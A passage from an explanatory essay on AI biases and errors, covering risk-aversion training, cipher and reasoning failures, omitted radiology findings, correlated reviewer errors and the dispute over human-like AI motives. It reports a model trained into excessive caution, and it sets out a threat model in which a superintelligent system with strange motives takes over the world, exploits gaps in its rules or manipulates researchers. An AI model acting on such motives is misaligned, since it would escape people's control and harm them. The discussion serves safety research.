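The training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test how much risk it would accept. All four models also became more likely to choose immediate rewards, which could make deferred payment expensive. Developers might want to wait five years before paying for work they cannot yet judge. They would then have to offer about $633 instead of $393 to a system that discounts the future by 10% a year, and about $3,000 to one that discounts it by 50%.

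Developers can safely train risk aversion only on small gambles, but it has to hold when a system could gain enormous power. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse when stakes were low, then tested it on astronomically high ones. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

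*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which adjusts a single model's sensitivity to risk during use, without retraining. This would help when some tasks need more caution than others, but anyone who gained control of the setting could make the model less cautious.

It is also uncertain whether a model's trained caution would persist when gains are reworded as losses, a change that undoes human caution. Dhoot's team tested five changes of format, including replacing numerical probabilities with words and removing the fixed list of options, but none redescribed gains as losses. A model can learn to choose cautiously in most tests without learning a consistent utility function. A simple check would be to offer it the sure 10 and the 5% chance of 1,000, then describe the same payoffs as losses from 1,000.

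## Errors that people do not make, and what they mean for oversight

A system without human biases would still make mistakes, and it would be no safer if developers had only exchanged familiar errors for strange ones. Language models already make some errors with no close human counterpart. These errors come from how developers train and instruct models, so a model can have them alongside human biases, as GPT-4 did. How much harm the unfamiliar errors do depends largely on whether the system's overseers can find them in time.

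### Answers that follow probable wording

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To decode the message, the reader counts back the same number of places, which works equally well whatever the message says. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the words formed a likely sequence, but only 13% when they formed an unlikely one. GPT-4 reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

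McCoy's team had predicted this from the training. A model that learns to predict text learns which sentences are common, and it may rely on that knowledge even when the task makes it irrelevant. Suppose a model's rough decoding of the letters favours the correct message over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong message is 100 times as common in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the odds for the correct message are

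20 × 1/100 = 1/5

The model therefore favours the wrong message by 5 to 1. This would be a sensible way to read smudged handwriting, but a cipher has an exact answer.

A model's accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The same happened with text encoded by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place version of a sentence saying that something was not exactly planned from the beginning, but it decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

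People also see what they expect to see, as when a proofreader misses a typo. But someone who loses count while decoding a cipher usually ends up with gibberish, which is easy to notice. GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning, so a reader without the original could not tell it was wrong.

Reasoning training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five simple tasks, but when the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", the model sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

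High accuracy can also hide a difficulty. o1-preview scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but it needed far more reasoning for the second letters. Limiting its reasoning might therefore have exposed a weakness that the scores did not show.

The model dates from September 2024, so the effect may be much smaller in current systems. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run code for steps that should not depend on probability. That would work for ciphers and arithmetic, but no short program can diagnose a rare illness whose symptoms look like those of a common one. If the same tendency affects medical advice, it will do the most harm in unusual cases, where a doctor may most want help.

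### Strange answers to the classic problems

Models have also failed the standard tests of human bias in ways that people do not. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models from 2023 twelve problems, including the Linda problem and the Wason selection task, and posed each problem ten times. The table shows the results for five of the models. A few responses contained no answer.

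| Model | Correct | Wrong in the usual human way | Wrong in another way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude 2 | 65% | 13% | 22% |
| Bard | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 17% | 61% |

Across all seven models, only about 19% of the wrong answers were the ones people typically give. Some of the others contradicted themselves. On a version of the Wason task, Bard worked out which two cards to turn over but gave only one of them as its answer.

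The Monty Hall problem is another example. A quiz show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but people commonly think it makes no difference. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer, but only after writing that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching. A tester who looked only at the final answer would have mistaken this for the human error.

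The models often gave different answers when given the same problem again. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat this as another type of irrationality. However, psychologists usually give each person each problem only once, so the experiment cannot show that models are less consistent than people.

The strangest errors may disappear as models improve. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite research by Hagendorff and colleagues on successive OpenAI models. On the problems studied, the smaller models mostly gave unusual wrong answers, larger ones gave the intuitive wrong answers typical of people, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct.

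### Biases outside the human list

A tester who works only from the list of human biases will miss any that people lack, such as a preference for machine-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between products, research papers and films from descriptions, some written by people and some by models. The models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did.

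This looks like favouritism towards one's own group, but it need not involve any sense of belonging. A model may prefer wording that it finds probable, as human raters do to a lesser extent. Either way, a small business that writes its own advertisements could lose customers who let AI assistants shop for them. A model that reviews another model's work might also be too lenient.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unknown biases in models that judge answers. The method starts with seven known biases and runs for up to four rounds.

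1. A larger model, the "teacher", rewrites wrong answers so that they appeal to a known bias, for example by making them longer.
2. The model under test compares each rewritten answer with a correct one and explains its choice.
3. Whenever it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to reveal more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations and proposes new biases that might account for them.
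5. The researchers keep a proposed bias if rewriting a separate set of wrong answers to appeal to it makes the model err more often.

The search confirmed 14 biases in Qwen3-8B and 48 in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The biases included preferences for unusual information and for answers that exactly match the source text. Across seven small models, appealing to the confirmed biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

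These counts are probably too high, because any increase in errors is enough to confirm a bias, and a few increases will occur by chance. Lai and colleagues did not test people, so some of the biases may be human ones under new names. The teacher can propose only the biases it recognises, and it may overlook some of the same ones as the model under test. Even so, the method can find problems that a fixed checklist would miss.

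### A lapse that looks human

Some new errors closely resemble human ones. In a well-known experiment, researchers added a matchbook-sized gorilla to a chest scan, and 83% of the radiologists searching the scan for lung nodules failed to report the gorilla. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) looked for a similar lapse in language models. Each of 64 invented radiology cases described a nodule and a dangerous finding that the instruction did not mention, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The table shows how often four models reported the dangerous finding.

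| Model | Asked for all significant findings | Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% |

When Shin told the models to report only the nodule, none of them reported the danger, which mainly shows that they follow instructions. The results in the table are more worrying, because a request for a detailed work-up does not forbid a warning.

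Shin also pasted shapes onto chest images and asked models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star while counting, although it nearly always mentioned one when asked to describe everything. Two of the twelve original images turned out not to be X-rays and two scenes were duplicates, but correcting for this did not change the direction of the results.

The resemblance to people may be superficial. A radiologist who fails to report the gorilla has usually not noticed it, even if her eyes passed over it, and she would presumably warn someone about a collapsed lung if she noticed one. A model may detect the finding but leave it out because the instruction seems to call for a narrow answer. Shin likewise attributes the omission to the instruction's effect on what the model reports, rather than to a human-like limit on perception. The effect varied greatly across the models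 in the wider study, and one flagship model reliably reported dangers whatever its task.

An overseer can easily miss this problem. These models would score highly on a test that covers only the nodule, and a doctor who was also asked only about the nodule might not look for anything else. In a trial with 24 cases, a separate model given an open-ended instruction to look for omissions restored every missing finding. This requires a second model call, but nobody has to know in advance what the first model will leave out.

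### Errors that people can foresee

The main argument for human-like errors is that people have long experience of them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made this case in their 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different From Human Mistakes*. People's mistakes tend to cluster in areas they know little about, and they often know that they are unsure. Institutions have adapted to human weaknesses, for example by rotating casino dealers before they get tired and by having hospital staff count instruments before closing a wound. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' mistakes are less clustered, and the models can be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. They suggest making models' errors more human-like or building new safeguards for the errors models make.

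People's expectations can make a capable model less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations after seeing whether someone answered a question correctly. A person who solves a hard physics problem can nearly always do simple arithmetic, so people assume the same of a model. When mistakes were serious, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because people trusted them on questions the models could not answer.

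People can foresee some errors that no person would make. Before testing GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues considered what its training rewarded and predicted that it would make more errors on unlikely messages. Someone who knows about this weakness can check unlikely answers more carefully. Most users, however, do not know how developers trained a model, so its errors are harder for them to foresee than the mistakes people make when tired.

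### When reviewer and system miss the same cases

The argument for different errors is that a human reviewer is more likely to catch them. Suppose a system and a reviewer each miss 10% of 1,000 cases. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of cases that both miss is

1,000 × (0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9)

| Correlation between their errors | Cases both miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
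| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

A reviewer adds nothing if she makes the same errors as the system she checks. A system that copied her biases exactly would therefore be the worst one for her to review, even if it were as accurate as a system with different weaknesses.

The errors of people and models are unlikely to be independent. Lampinen's team found that logic problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models. Using another model as the reviewer may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

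An unfamiliar error can also be hard to spot. A fluent but false decoding looks correct to a reader who does not repeat the work. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a colleague. If a reviewer sees the system's answer before judging a case, the reviewer's errors may therefore become more correlated with the system's, even if the two had different weaknesses to begin with.

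One system's errors can be easier to predict, while another's are more independent of the reviewer's own. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer may not have time to check every case. If the errors are human-like, she knows that 80 of them are in a certain group of 200 cases, so she checks that group first. But she overlooks 55% of the errors she sees, as she would if her errors and the system's had a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are unfamiliar, they are spread evenly over the 1,000 cases, but she overlooks only 10% of those she sees.

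| Cases she can check | Human-like errors caught | Unfamiliar errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 36 | 18 |
| 400 | 38 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 90 |

With these invented figures, human-like errors are easier to manage if she can check fewer than about 430 cases, and unfamiliar errors are easier if she can check more. A company that spot-checks thousands of customer service replies is near the top of the table, and a hospital where a doctor reads every scan is at the bottom.

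Both arguments assume that the reviewer cannot learn more about where errors occur. If researchers discovered that 80 of the unfamiliar errors also lay within a known group of 200 cases, she could catch 72 of them by checking only that group, twice as many as with the human-like errors. Finding out where a model fails could therefore be more useful than training it to make human-like errors.

### Biases that people and machines pass back and forth

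A reviewer's biases can change as she works with a system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In one task, people briefly saw twelve faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. They leaned slightly towards "more sad", choosing it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

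When new participants made the same judgments and saw the network's answers, they gradually became more inclined to choose "more sad" themselves. The effect was larger than when people saw other people's answers, partly because the network had exaggerated the original bias and partly because of how people regarded AI systems. Participants often underestimated how much the network had influenced them. People who worked with an accurate system became more accurate, so the same process can also help.

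This weakens the case for copying human biases so that people can recognise them. A system may amplify a bias it copies, and the people who are supposed to catch it may already share it. An unfamiliar bias could spread in the same way. If models tend to choose machine-written prose, for instance, and editors learn from those choices, the editors may come to prefer it too. Recording their own judgment before seeing the system's answer would help reviewers stay independent, though it would take longer.

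### How human-like motives have to be

A wider dispute about human-likeness concerns AI systems' motives rather than their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that strange motives would be disastrous in a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person. Carlsmith's reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

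1. Current training methods produce systems driven by a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn rewards.
2. The world that such a system would most like to create is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and create it.
4. Building such a system with current methods would therefore end in disaster.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, doubts the first step but finds it plausible. Evolution could not directly give people the goal of spreading their genes, because people had no concept of genes until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns human concepts such as honesty early in training, so later training can build on them. But he finds some recorded reasoning by current models eerily strange.

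Carlsmith's main objection is that safety does not require a system to want exactly the right future. It may be enough that the system follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Suppose one system cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", his name for a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The second system is still safe if those cases never arise or do little harm. He compares this to programs that recognise cats in photographs, which work well enough on most new photographs even though they make mistakes on specially altered images that would not fool a person.

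Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A system pursuing a goal may search for a plan that its rules don't forbid, whereas a misclassified cat doesn't try to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Strange motives also make a system's behavior in new situations harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

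In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that some concepts need a closer match, and manipulation is his main example. Killing people or escaping from a company's servers is plainly wrong, so a system does not need a subtle understanding of ethics to rule it out. It is much harder to say when persuasion becomes manipulation, and a superintelligent system would have to decide this in cases that people could not understand. Carlsmith would like to postpone most such questions until AI systems can help answer them. But he worries that the question of manipulation cannot wait, because the systems helping researchers could already manipulate them.

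In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes considers hypothetical AI systems that learn in much the same way as the human brain. He proposes deliberately copying two human drives as a starting point: feeling good when friends are happy and wanting their approval. With sympathy alone, a powerful system might keep everyone permanently drugged to make them happy. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval counteracts this, because it leads people to take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want.

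He would leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and pleasure in an enemy's suffering. He also worries that the useful drives may work only among people of roughly equal power. If a person is honest partly because she might get caught, a system with the same motives that could never get caught might not be honest. Copying a human motive therefore does not guarantee human behaviour, and a bias that restrains a person may not restrain a machine in a different position.

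Developers' published specifications for how their models should behave also differ on human-likeness. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes Claude as a new kind of entity but says Claude's ethics should stay grounded in human traditions. One reason it gives is that people have experience with human-like minds and very little with alien ones. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules about whose instructions take priority, and it tells the model not to pursue goals of its own. Both say models should be honest about uncertainty, which people often are not. These documents state what the companies want, so they are not evidence of how the models behave.

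### From motives to biases

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not apply directly to biases. It depends on a system that relentlessly pursues a goal people would hate, whereas a model that decodes a cipher badly is not pursuing such a goal. Motives and biases can also vary independently, since accurate judgment can serve any goal and a system with strange goals could still show the same anchoring bias as people.

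Carlsmith's reply applies better here. A strange error on some input does not show that a system is unsafe in the situations where people will use it, so testers have to find out where the errors occur and how much harm they do. It hardly matters if a program that reads medical scans is bad at decoding ciphers, but a patient could die if it tends to leave collapsed lungs out of its reports.

Motives are hardest to distinguish from biases when the biases are preferences, such as omission bias and partiality to one's own family. A system without such a preference may do things that people find wrong even when its beliefs are accurate. The case for making AI systems human-like is stronger for these biases than for overconfidence or the Linda error, which few people would want to keep once they understood them.
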